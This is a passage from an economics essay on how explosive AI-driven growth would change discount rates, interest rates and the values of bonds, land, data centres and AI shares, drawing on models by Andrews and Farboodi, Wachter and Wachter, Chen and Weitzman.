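Hyperbolic discounters may also abandon their own plans, because they value a trade-off between two future dates differently once the first date arrives. Hyperbolic growth does not cause this reversal. On the 50-year path, people would give up 0.138 units in year 25 for one unit in year 40, whether they decide today or in year 25. A unit 15 years from today is worth more, 0.42 units now, because people get richer more slowly over the next 15 years than between years 25 and 40.

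### Why unlimited wealth and extinction look alike to investors

At t* the discount factor reaches zero, because one more unit of consumption adds nothing for people who already have an unlimited amount. The formula doesn't apply beyond t*, so the 0.022 it gives for T = 60 in the 50-year example, where the path ends at year 50, is meaningless. If consumption stays unlimited after t*, every later payoff is worth zero.

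A payoff is also worth zero if nobody is alive to receive it. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) models an unknown date after which asset holdings stop affecting anyone's well-being, either because scarcity has ended ("bliss") or because humanity has ("doom"). In the model, asset prices depend on how likely that date is to come before a payoff, but not on which outcome it brings.

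At the benchmark discount rate of 5%, a payoff of 1 due in 40 years is worth 0.135 today. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate to 6% and reduces that value to 0.091. A 1% yearly chance of bliss has the same effect, because an investor has no reason to provide for either outcome.

Finance theory normally excludes a discount factor of zero because an investor could then acquire a payoff for nothing and might gain from it. In the July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi explain that this argument fails in both extreme cases because the gain is worthless. They also show that a change in the probability of doom or bliss alters the prices of all assets that pay out on the same date by the same percentage, so it cannot explain a change in the *ratio* of two such prices.

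The equivalence holds only for complete extinction. In a disaster that people survive, they are poorer, and safe payoffs become more valuable.

### Does everyone have to get richer?

Bliss requires that everybody has all they want, which growth in average consumption does not guarantee. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which production generates data that make machines more productive, and output becomes infinite at a finite date while wages stagnate. Someone who lives on a constant wage is no richer in year 40 than today, so for them a payoff of 1 in year 40 is worth 0.67 today, about 25 times its value to someone whose consumption follows the average path.

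Workers do better in other models. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages become infinite along with output when machines also take over enough of the research. The value of a fixed payoff to ordinary people therefore depends on what work machines do and who owns them, as well as on the growth rate.

Inequality can make interest rates fall when growth accelerates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which households differ and the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

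Extra consumption might also keep its value when everyone gets richer. Chow and his co-authors discuss two ways this could happen:

- People might care only about how much they consume relative to others. If everyone's consumption rises equally, an extra unit is then worth as much as before.
- New goods might keep appearing, so that rich people always have something further they want to buy.

In either case only pure time preference would remain, and the 40-year payoff would again be worth 0.67. The extreme version of the first case is implausible, since people clearly gain something from heating and medicine whatever their neighbours have. The second is harder to dismiss, because θ is estimated from the choices of people in today's economy, and those choices are weak evidence of how someone a hundred times richer would value goods that do not exist yet.

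### Is total welfare still finite?

The discount factor compares small gains at two dates, so it is well defined at every date before t*. But the total of all present and future well-being may be infinite, depending mainly on whether θ is above 1.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes a person's well-being in a year as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

or ū + log c when θ = 1. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all, with death counted as zero. If θ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so well-being can never exceed ū. If θ is 1 or less, it has no upper limit.

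Jones chooses ū so that a year of life in the United States is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with common estimates. If θ = 2 and today's consumption is 1, well-being is 7 − 1/c. Well-being is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption, a gain of one sixth.

Jones's function also applies to the 50-year example. With ρ at 1%, total discounted welfare per person is 600 without growth, 667 under steady 2% growth and 679 on the hyperbolic path, if consumption stays infinite after year 50. The singularity thus adds 12, or less than 2%, to the steady-growth total. That gain is large in money terms, worth about 12 years of present consumption, but small compared with the value the function assigns to being alive.

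With θ = 1, well-being becomes infinite at t* and stays infinite, so total welfare is infinite. The welfare accumulated before t* is still finite, because the logarithm of consumption rises slowly. If θ is below 1, welfare before t* is finite only when 1 − θ is smaller than ε. With θ = 0.5, for example, it is finite if ε is 1 but infinite if ε is 0.5 or less.

Infinite total welfare does not change the value of a small payoff, which is still 0.134 in year 40 when θ = 1. But it makes whole growth paths impossible to rank. A singularity in 40 years and one in 400 years would both have infinite welfare, so we could not use total welfare to justify preferring the earlier one. The problem comes from taking infinite consumption literally, and disappears if consumption eventually levels off and ρ is positive.

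### Would people still save enough to cause the explosion?

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, but explosive growth requires investment in machines. The simple models avoid this problem by assuming that people save a constant share of output. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their saving rule might not be the best one, but consider it enough that some rule produces hyperbolic growth, unless markets fail badly. Their argument shows that people could fund explosive growth but leaves open whether they would want to. Korinek and Suh also prove their result for a constant saving rate, but growth still explodes when they simulate an economy in which people choose how much to save.

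Farboodi and her co-authors address the question directly. In their model, households choose their own saving, and output is roughly

Y = N^η × K

where K is capital, N is the stock of data and η, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra data help. Each unit of output adds a unit of data. If households save a share s of output, capital grows by s units for each unit of data, so in the long run K is about s × N. Capital and data then both grow at the rate s × N^η, and output grows at (1 + η) × s × N^η.

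The return on a machine is N^η. By the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at about N^η/θ once returns are high enough to make ρ and depreciation unimportant. If the saving share settles down, consumption and output must grow at the same rate, which gives

s = 1 / ((1 + η) × θ)

With η at 0.5 and θ at 2, households save a third of output up to the singularity. The prospect of wealth discourages saving, but the rising return on machines encourages it, and the two effects balance at a positive saving rate. The high interest rates are the returns that the new machines earn, so they don't stop the growth explosion.

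A higher θ delays the singularity without preventing it. If machines currently return 10% a year and θ = 2, output initially grows at 5% a year. Since output growth in this model has a feedback exponent of η/(1 + η), or one third, the singularity is 60 years away. With θ = 4, households save half as much, growth starts at 2.5%, and the singularity is 120 years away.

The argument is weaker for low values of θ. With η at 0.5, the formula requires people to save more than their entire income if θ is below two thirds. Farboodi and her co-authors count any feasible path with infinite welfare as optimal, which covers cases where θ is 1 or less. But this standard is too loose to predict behaviour, because it cannot rank a saving rate of 10% against one of 50%. They also assume a single representative household, so the model does not show what would happen if a few people owned most of the machines.

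The investment returns that drive explosive growth also lower the present value of fixed payoffs. In the 60-year case, one unit invested in machines today would grow to 729 units after 40 years, so a fixed payoff of 1 at that date is worth only 1/729, or about 0.001, today.

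## Which long-lived investments gain value when growth accelerates?

Most investments pay income, such as rent or profit, that usually rises as the economy grows. How strongly that income rises determines whether accelerating growth makes an investment more or less valuable.

### The payoff-sensitivity formula

Suppose that a payoff rises by b% whenever consumption per person rises by 1%. This number b is the payoff sensitivity. A payoff that would be 1 at today's consumption level is then (c(T)/c(0))^b at date T, and multiplying it by the Ramsey discount factor gives

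present value = e^(−ρT) × (c(T)/c(0))^(b − θ)

*Consumption-Based Asset Pricing with Higher Cumulants* (Martin, 2013) uses the same formula, averaged over uncertain growth. A riskless bond has b = 0, a claim on all of the economy's consumption has b = 1, and values above 1 roughly describe shares in companies with debt.

Faster growth raises c(T)/c(0), so it lowers the present value if b is below θ, leaves it unchanged if they are equal, and raises it if b is above θ. The table shows a payoff in 40 years with ρ at 1% and θ at 2. By then, consumption is 2.2 times today's level under steady 2% growth and 5 times today's level on the 50-year hyperbolic path.

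| b | Payoff, steady growth | Payoff, hyperbolic growth | Value today, steady | Value today, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 11 | 125 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

An investment whose payoff keeps pace with the economy (b = 1) loses more than half its value. Its payoff is five times as large on the hyperbolic path as at today's consumption level, but each unit is worth a twenty-fifth as much to the people who receive it.

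The payoff forecast and the discount rate have to assume the same growth. An analyst who expects the payoff to grow fivefold but keeps the steady-growth discount rate of 5% would value the payoff at 0.68, five times the correct figure.

The dividing line also depends on θ. At θ = 1.25, which the British reviewers recommend, the b = 1 payoff loses only 18% of its value, and at θ = 1 it loses none.

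Economists who evaluate public projects call b the project's beta. When growth is uncertain, a high beta raises the discount rate, because the project pays most when people are already rich. On the American figures in *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018), the rate would be 1.6% for a beta of 0 and 11.2% for a beta of 2. But a high beta also makes the expected payoff grow faster, and Dietz and colleagues show that this effect usually outweighs the first. In *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta*, Gollier (2023) argues that most institutions use nearly the same discount rate for every project, and that this causes a large loss of welfare.

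### When does a perpetual claim have a finite price?

On a hyperbolic path, a claim that pays continuously until t* is worth

∫ e^(−ρT) × (1 − T/t*)^((θ − b)/ε) dT, taken from 0 to t*

If b is above θ, the exponent is negative and the value of each payoff rises without limit as t* approaches. The total can still be finite, just as the area under 1/√x near zero is finite while the area under 1/x is not. It is finite when the exponent is above −1, which means

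b − θ < ε

With θ = 2 and ε = 1, b must be below 3.

| b | Value of payments to year 50, steady growth | Same, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 14.8 |
| 1 | 25.9 | 21.3 |
| 2 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| 2.5 | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| 3 | 64.9 | infinite |

A larger ε loosens the condition because consumption then stays moderate until closer to t*. The infinite price at b = 3 comes entirely from payments just before t*. The claim would be worth 136 if payments stopped a year before t*, and about 315 if they stopped a day before.

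Payments after t* make the condition stricter. If consumption stays infinite, each later payment has infinite value whenever b exceeds θ, so a claim that lasts forever has finite value only if b is at most θ.

Prices can also be infinite under steady growth, where a perpetual claim has a finite price only if ρ is greater than (b − θ) × g. In this example, that requires b to be below 2.5. In both cases, an infinite price is a sign that b cannot stay that high forever, because a payoff that always grew faster than the economy would eventually exceed everything the economy produces.

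### Bonds, land and data centres

An inflation-protected government bond has a b of zero and loses the most. Borrowing temporarily raises the sensitivity of a company's shares. Suppose a firm's income keeps pace with the economy, and it owes lenders a fixed sum equal to half its initial income. At first, a 1% rise in income raises what shareholders receive by 2%, so b is 2. After income has grown fivefold, the debt is small relative to income, and shareholders receive 9 times as much as at the start, instead of the 25 times that a constant b of 2 would imply. This payoff in year 40 is worth 0.24 on the hyperbolic path and 0.47 under steady growth.

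The sensitivity of land rent to output, b, depends on how easily other inputs can replace land. If the amount of land is fixed and growth comes from everything else, rent is proportional to output raised to the power 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so b = 1/σ. When σ is 1, b is 1 and rent is a constant share of output. With θ = 2, land breaks even when σ is 0.5 and gains from faster growth when σ is lower. Inputs that are hard to replace, or weak links, are therefore good investments if someone can own them.

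But the scarcity that enriches landowners also limits growth. In the earlier resource example with σ at 0.3, output can rise only 3.6-fold. As output nears that limit, resource rents approach 72 times their starting level and absorb nearly all income. Technology that uses land more efficiently would lower b.

Data centres consist mostly of short-lived equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, as saying that about 65% of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years. The rest went to data centres with lives of 7 to 40 years. Over six years, the hyperbolic path lowers the value of a fixed payoff by less than 2%, so the effect of growth on the discount rate hardly matters for a server.

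Obsolescence matters much more. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. If faster progress in chips makes people richer and old chips worthless, b is negative. Better software has the opposite effect, because old chips can run it. The buildings and power connections can outlast several generations of chips, so their value depends more on whether sites with electricity remain scarce.

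### What AI spending implies about growth

How much AI companies invest is a clue to how much growth they expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
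| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The forecasts have risen since. In February, the first four companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). By the end of October, Fitzgerald put their plans at $720–740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

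Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for this spending to break even. In their model, a firm's best capital stock is proportional to productivity, so if productivity rises by a factor B, the firm wants B times as much capital. They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Spending of $155 billion would then just maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, the companies must replace a year's losses on the old stock, build up to the new one, and replace three years' losses on that:

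620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75 × B) = 2,452

where 2,452 is total spending over the four years, in billions of dollars. The solution is B = 2.69, a productivity boom of about 2.7 times.

Wachter and Wachter project growth by assuming that another boom of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Growth from AI by 2030 | AI's share of output |
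|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The growth figures are cumulative additions to GDP. Output stays finite in every scenario, including the one called a singularity. Only the first boom comes from the spending data. The 50% probabilities are an assumption chosen to represent maximum uncertainty.

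Such a high probability could not last, for the same reason that b cannot stay high forever. With B at 2.69, a yearly boom probability of p makes AI productivity grow by an average of 1.69 × p a year. If investors require a 15% return, the value of the AI sector becomes infinite once p is permanently above about 9%. American shares yield dividends of only about 1%, so investors who want a return of about 8% must expect dividends to grow by 7% a year. From this, Wachter and Wachter infer a p of about 4% for the years after 2030. That estimate is probably too high, because companies also return money by buying back shares, which raises dividends per share without growth in total profits.

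The companies could be wrong about the first boom as well. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, or a race in which firms build for market shares that add up to more than the whole market. Treating each firm as the eventual sole survivor still gives booms ranging from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. But this calculation corrects only for the race, and if the firms are all too optimistic, every figure would still be too high.

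### AI shares cannot outgrow the economy forever

If payouts to shareholders rose in line with the AI sector's output, AI shares would have a very high b. In the moderate scenario, AI output rises 2.7-fold while GDP rises by 5%, giving a b of about 19. In the largest scenario, AI output rises nearly 20-fold and GDP by 58%, giving a b of about 6.5. The sensitivity falls as AI makes up more of the economy, and it approaches 1 as AI's share of output nears 100%.

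Because of this limit, AI shares could gain from the early part of an acceleration and lose from the last part. If AI payouts start at 3% of all consumption and have a b of 3, they reach 100% shortly after year 41 on the 50-year path, and from then on b can be no higher than 1. A payoff in year 40 is worth 3.4 today, but one in year 49 is worth only 0.41, compared with 1.6 under steady growth.

### Effects on interest rates and the equity premium

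Wachter and Wachter also calculate how possible booms would affect the safe interest rate and the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares. They separate aversion to risk from aversion to uneven consumption over time, whereas θ combines the two. The table uses a risk aversion of 3 and a 4% yearly chance of a boom.

| Economy | Safe rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | 3.63% | 0.39% |
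| Moderate | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| Transformative | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| "Singularity" | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI is the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

The safe rate rises because people expect to be richer, but uncertainty about the booms gives them a reason to save, which limits the increase. The equity premium rises because shares pay most after a boom, when people need the money least. The paper's abstract reports increases of about half a percentage point in the safe rate and three points in the premium. The three-point increase occurs only when AI has become the whole economy.

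The premium here is for a claim on all consumption, with b = 1. Wachter and Wachter use time preferences equivalent to θ = 1, so b equals θ and faster growth should not change the claim's value. Its price is 49.5 times yearly consumption in every row, as expected. The levels are less convincing than the changes because the model gives an equity premium of 0.39% without AI, while Wachter and Wachter use 5% when they interpret stock prices.

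### AI shares as insurance

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone's consumption rises with the average. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers investors who become poorer when AI succeeds. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of an appendix. AI agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest from his specification and tests, revising it until he was satisfied. He then corrected a few errors by hand.

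In the model, a singularity is a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50%. The typical household's share of consumption halves, so its consumption falls by 25%. The rest of total consumption goes to the owners of private AI capital. Dividends from publicly traded AI companies rise 3.2-fold, and other dividends rise by 20%.

With a risk aversion of 4, a household whose consumption has fallen to 0.75 of its earlier level values an extra unit of consumption 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much as before. If it had shared equally in the gains, it would value an extra unit 0.2 times as much as before.

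| | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend after the singularity (1 before) | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Value to a household that loses 25% | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| Value to a household that gains 50% | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The last row follows the payoff-sensitivity formula. AI dividends have a b of about 2.9, which is below 4, so the singularity makes them less valuable to a household that shares in the gains. For a household that loses consumption, they work like insurance because they pay most when the household needs the money.

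AI shares act as insurance against a singularity, which raises their price before one occurs. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. With a 0.1% chance, the multiples are 10.4 and 9.8. A risk of extinction narrows the gap, because the insurance is useless if nobody survives to collect it.

Households cannot insure themselves fully because much AI capital is not for sale. Founders and early investors hold some of it, and some will belong to companies that do not exist yet. If households could buy all of it, most of the price gap would disappear.

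The price of AI shares becomes infinite if a singularity would cut the household's consumption severely enough. In Chen's example, this happens when each year brings a 0.5% chance of a singularity that raises total consumption tenfold but halves the household's own. This result depends on the assumption that such singularities can recur, each making the household poorer. If only one could occur, the same numbers would give a price of about 163 times dividends.

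There is little evidence for this insurance motive. The paper notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but faster growth in profits would have the same effect. The household's loss is also an assumption. Someone who already owns many AI shares and depends little on wages might well become richer, and would then have no reason to pay extra for insurance.

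### Who captures the gains?

AI could make the economy much richer without making current shareholders richer. Competition may force companies to pass the gains on to customers, and new companies may displace today's leaders. Spending on AI is already reducing the cash available to shareholders. Over the year to September 2026, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the cash left after investment, fell by 70% to about $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Investors have begun to object, and *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports one such reaction.

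Governments may also redistribute the gains. In Chen's tenfold example, a 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times its present consumption instead of half, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted. The household would then no longer need AI shares as insurance, so their price would fall even though the tax does not apply to their dividends. A tax on the dividends would lower the price further.

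Without redistribution, people who expect to lose may try to stop AI development altogether. The paper includes a proof that very risk-averse households would do so even when the total gains are positive. Chen warns in the preface that the proof is wrong as written and works only if there is no risk of extinction.

The payoff-sensitivity formula can include the risk of expropriation. If investors face a yearly chance h of losing the whole claim, its value is multiplied by e^(−hT). The payoff with b = 3 in year 40 was worth 3.4 under hyperbolic growth and 1.5 under steady growth. A 2% yearly chance of expropriation on the hyperbolic path reduces the 3.4 to 1.5, which cancels the gain from acceleration.

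Dilution also slows the growth of payouts per share. In February 2026 Oracle announced a $50 billion programme to finance its expansion, partly by selling new shares. Selling shares at a fair price does not by itself hurt existing owners, because the company receives assets of equal value, but part of the future growth in profits belongs to the new shareholders. If total payouts grow 125-fold in 40 years while the number of shares grows by 2% a year, the payout per share grows only 56-fold. An investor who estimates b from the profits of the whole AI sector will therefore overvalue a share bought today.

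## What changes if the explosion is uncertain or growth levels off?

If explosive growth is possible but unlikely, most fixed payoffs in the distant future are worth nearly as much as under steady growth, because their value comes mainly from futures in which people are still fairly poor when the payoff arrives. If growth explodes and then levels off, payoffs more than about two centuries away can be worth more than under steady growth.

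### Averaging over possible futures

A fixed payoff has a different discount factor in each possible future, which economists call the stochastic discount factor. Its value today is the average of these factors, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the 50-year hyperbolic path and a 90% chance of steady 2% growth, with ρ at 1% and θ at 2. A payoff of 1 in 40 years is then worth

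0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.124

The payoff loses 8% of its steady-growth value, compared with 80% if the explosion were certain. A project that costs 0.1 today and produces this payoff remains worth doing until the chance of the hyperbolic path reaches about a third.

A payoff after year 50 is worth nothing on the hyperbolic path if consumption stays infinite. All its value then comes from the futures without an explosion, so it is worth 90% of its steady-growth value. A payoff in year 60, for example, is worth 0.045 instead of 0.050. The percentage loss cannot exceed the probability of an explosion, however distant the payoff.

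Averaging the discount *rates* instead undervalues the payoff. Over 40 years, the rate averages 5% under steady growth and 9% on the hyperbolic path. The weighted average is 5.4%, which gives a value of 0.115. The error grows quickly after that, because the hyperbolic rate rises without limit. Averaging the rates would value a payoff in year 50 at zero even if the chance of an explosion were one in a million.

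The correct discount rate is the speed at which the average discount factor shrinks. In this example it starts at 5%, peaks at just under 5.4% around year 36, and returns to 5% by year 50. By then the discount rate on the hyperbolic path is infinite, but that path no longer contributes to the average.

### A constant yearly chance of an explosion

An explosion could also arrive without warning. Suppose that each year brings a chance h of a sudden explosion that makes consumption unlimited. A payoff at date T has value only if no explosion has happened by then, which has a probability of e^(−hT). Multiplying this by the steady-growth discount factor gives

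D(T) = e^(−(ρ + θg + h)T)

so the yearly chance h is simply added to the discount rate. This is why a 1% yearly chance of bliss raised the rate from 5% to 6% in the earlier example. The loss has no cap here, because an explosion becomes almost certain if people wait long enough.

The explosion need not be infinite to have nearly the full effect. If it multiplies consumption by J, a later payoff keeps a fraction J^(−θ) of its value. If such events can recur, they add

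h × (1 − J^(−θ))

to the discount rate. With θ at 2, a 1% yearly chance has these effects:

| Consumption after the event | Change in discount rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Halves | −3.00 |
| Falls by a quarter | −0.78 |
| Doubles | +0.75 |
| Rises tenfold | +0.99 |
| Becomes infinite | +1.00 |

A tenfold rise in consumption has almost the same effect on the safe discount rate as an infinite one. Whether a possible singularity raises or lowers that rate depends on whether the people receiving the payoff become richer. The typical household in Chen's model loses a quarter of its consumption in a singularity and has a risk aversion of 4. For that household, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity without extinction lowers the safe discount rate by about 2.2 percentage points.

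### Why uncertain rates fall with the horizon

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved that when the discount rate is uncertain, the effective rate approaches the lowest long-run rate that has any chance of occurring. He considered several scenarios, each with a discount rate that settles at some long-run level, and averaged their discount factors. The effective rate at any date is then an average of the scenarios' rates, weighted by each scenario's probability times its discount factor. Discount factors shrink faster in high-rate scenarios, so those scenarios gradually lose their weight in the average.

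*Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) gives an example in which the discount rate is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 3% forever. The effective rate starts at 2%, falls to about 1.4% after 100 years and 1.15% after 200, and keeps approaching 1%.

Weitzman's scenarios included one in which an unimaginable new technology brings "prodigious" progress and another in which the world is crowded and polluted and progress disappoints. By his argument, the second scenario would account for most of the present value of a fixed payoff if the payoff were far enough away, even if that scenario were much less likely.

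The same reasoning applies to an unknown yearly chance, h, of an explosion. If h is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it adds 1 percentage point to the discount rate at first, but only 0.24 points after 100 years, because h is probably zero if a century has passed without an explosion. A payoff in 100 years keeps 57% of its steady-growth value, compared with 37% if h were known to be 1%.

Weitzman's result applies to payoffs that are unrelated to the state of the economy. If a payoff grows fast enough with consumption, the explosive future gains weight instead. With a payoff sensitivity b of 3, a 10% chance of the hyperbolic path raises the value of a payoff due in 40 years from 1.5 to 1.7. About a fifth of the 1.7 comes from the explosive future.

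The decline also requires differences in rates to last. Masoliver and colleagues studied real interest rates in 14 countries over periods of 87 to 318 years, using a model in which rates fluctuate around an average. In the nine countries with fairly stable rates, the average was 2.7% but the effective long-run rate was 2.1%. The effective rate stopped falling within 30 years. That 0.6-point reduction is larger than the peak increase of almost 0.4 points from a 10% chance of the hyperbolic path.

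Britain and France have already replaced a constant discount rate with a declining schedule for other reasons. In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) considered whether the United States should do the same.

Averaging discount factors also matters when people disagree about ρ and θ. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) estimates these preferences for 79,273 people in 76 countries and uses them to calculate the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon. The damage was $5.4 using everyone's average preferences, but $30.5 when calculated separately for each person and then averaged, because a patient minority put a very high value on preventing distant damage.

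### Should we average present values or future values?

Weitzman's method averages what a future payoff is worth today. The economist Christian Gollier proposed a seemingly equivalent method, which averages what today's cost would grow to if someone invested the money instead. The two methods can give opposite answers.

Suppose the interest rate will be either 1% or 5% forever, with equal probability, and a project pays 1 in 100 years. Weitzman's approach averages the project's present value across the two rates, which gives 0.187. Gollier's approach compares the project with a unit invested today, which would grow to an average of 75.6 (either 2.7 or 148), so the project is worth only 1/75.6, or 0.013. As the horizon lengthens, the effective discount rate falls towards the lowest possible rate under Weitzman's approach and rises towards the highest under Gollier's.

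Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They explain that both methods leave out how much an extra unit of consumption is worth in each future. If the interest rate turns out to be 5%, people will be much richer in 100 years than if it is 1%, so the 148 units go to people who need them less.

With θ at 1 and ρ at 1%, people in the high-rate future consume 55 times as much after a century, so the future-value average should give their outcome 1/55 of the weight. The weighted average is then 5.34 instead of 75.6, and the project is worth 1/5.34, or 0.187, the same as under the present-value method.

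Weitzman's original formula is right when θ is 1, because news about interest rates does not change how much people consume today. When θ is 2, people who learn that returns will be high immediately consume more. An extra unit today is worth less to them, so the present-value average needs adjusting, which raises the project's value in this example to about 0.33. The effective rate still falls towards the lowest possible rate for any θ, if people choose their saving optimally and the differences in returns are permanent.

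The puzzle does not affect the calculation of 0.124 for the 40-year payoff. Present consumption is the same on the hyperbolic and steady paths, and the Ramsey discount factor already accounts for how rich people are in each future.

### The precautionary effect

For ordinary fluctuations in growth, economists use an extended Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θμ − ½θ²σ²

Here μ is the average yearly growth of log consumption, which is close to the average percentage growth rate, and σ² is the variance of that growth. The last term is the precautionary effect. People want to save more when the future is uncertain, which lowers the rate on safe investments.

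Uncertainty about future consumption raises the average value of an extra unit, because a bad outcome raises that value by more than an equally large good outcome lowers it. Suppose people are equally likely to consume 1 or 3 units. With θ at 2, an extra unit is worth 1 if they consume 1 and 1/9 if they consume 3, an average of 0.56. If they were certain to consume 2, it would be worth 0.25. Gollier (1997) proved in *Discounting an Uncertain Future* that uncertain growth lowers the best discount rate under several common assumptions about preferences.

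Year-to-year fluctuations in consumption growth have only a small effect on the discount rate. *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* gives a variance of 0.00123 for American consumption growth between 1889 and 2009. With θ at 2, this variance lowers the discount rate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Uncertainty about the long-run trend matters much more, because its effects accumulate. Suppose growth will be constant at an unknown rate, normally distributed with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average discount rate over T years is then 5% − 0.02% × T. Each dollar paid in 40 years is worth $0.186 today, compared with $0.135 if growth were known to be 2%. For a dollar paid in 100 years, the values are $0.050 and $0.007.

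In *Evaluation of long-dated assets*, Gollier (2015) showed that this kind of uncertainty leaves the shortest-term rates unchanged and lowers safe rates more at longer horizons. If growth is normally distributed, uncertainty raises the discount rate for risky payoffs when b exceeds θ/2, but it also raises the expected payoff.

Very long-run results depend heavily on unlikely disasters. In the normal-distribution example, the average rate falls below zero after 250 years because there is always some chance that consumption will shrink forever. Gollier also estimated the probability of economic catastrophes from 60 cases in 3,500 country-years. Allowing for uncertainty in that estimate gave him a safe rate of −2.6% for a 200-year payoff. At longer horizons the rate approached −203%, which is the rate in an economy that suffers a catastrophe every year. No government should use such a figure,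 and the result is a reason to doubt any far-future discount rate that depends on the worst imaginable scenario.

### When the normal distribution fails

The extended rule is exact when growth follows a normal distribution, but rare explosions violate this assumption badly. If consumption has a 1% chance each year of rising tenfold and θ is 2, the possible jump raises average growth enough to add 4.6 percentage points to the discount rate. It also raises the variance so much that the precautionary term subtracts 10.6 points. The rule therefore lowers the rate by 6 points when it should raise it by 0.99 points.

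The rule gives the wrong sign whenever the jump is larger than about 2.7-fold. It assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, so it treats a chance of enormous gains as if it came with an equal risk of enormous losses. Martin derived a version with further terms, including one for skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. Rare large gains make the skewness positive, which raises the safe rate. For explosions this large, averaging over the scenarios directly is simpler.

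American data show that ordinary growth is not normally distributed either, but when θ is 2, the measured skewness and frequency of extreme years change the discount rate by only about two thousandths of a percentage point.

Rare disasters affect safe rates far more than rare explosions do. In Martin's example, a disaster strikes once every 1,000 years on average and reduces consumption by 64%. With a risk aversion of 4, this lowers the safe rate by 5.9 percentage points. An equally rare explosion can raise the rate by at most 0.1 points, even if it makes everyone infinitely rich. A small chance of collapse could therefore outweigh a much larger chance of an explosion.

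### If consumption rises 100-fold and then stops

So far, consumption after an explosion has stayed infinite or kept growing. But physical limits could make it level off. Suppose consumption per person rises quickly to M times its present level and then stays there. The discount factor is then

D(T) = e^(−ρT) × M^(−θ)

Once growth stops, the second factor no longer changes, so the discount rate falls back to ρ, or 1%. Under steady growth, the rate stays at 5%. Payoffs far enough in the future are therefore worth more if growth levels off than if it stays steady.

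The crossover comes when steady growth has made people equally rich, which happens at

T = ln M / g

With M at 100 and steady growth of 2%, the date is ln 100 / 0.02, or about 230 years away. It does not depend on ρ or θ. If consumption levelled off at 10 times its present level, the date would be about 115 years away, and at 1,000 times, about 345.

| Years until payoff | Value today of 1 million, steady growth | Same, 100-fold plateau |
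|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,738 | 37 |
| 200 | 45 | 14 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 1.8 |

On the plateau, the payoff is worth about 16 times as much at 300 years but less than a hundredth as much at 100 years.

The large ratios at long horizons apply to very small values. If the 50-year hyperbolic path levels off at 100 times present consumption, all later payments from a perpetuity paying 1 a year are worth 0.006 today. They would be worth about 1.7 under steady growth. The plateau therefore makes almost no difference to the perpetuity's total value of 14.8.

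### A gradual plateau

Growth could also slow down without exploding first. Sterner (1994), in *Discounting in a world of limited growth*, pointed out that the resulting fall in discount rates would make the distant future more valuable. *Planetary boundaries* models this with a logistic curve, on which the growth rate is

g × (1 − c/C)

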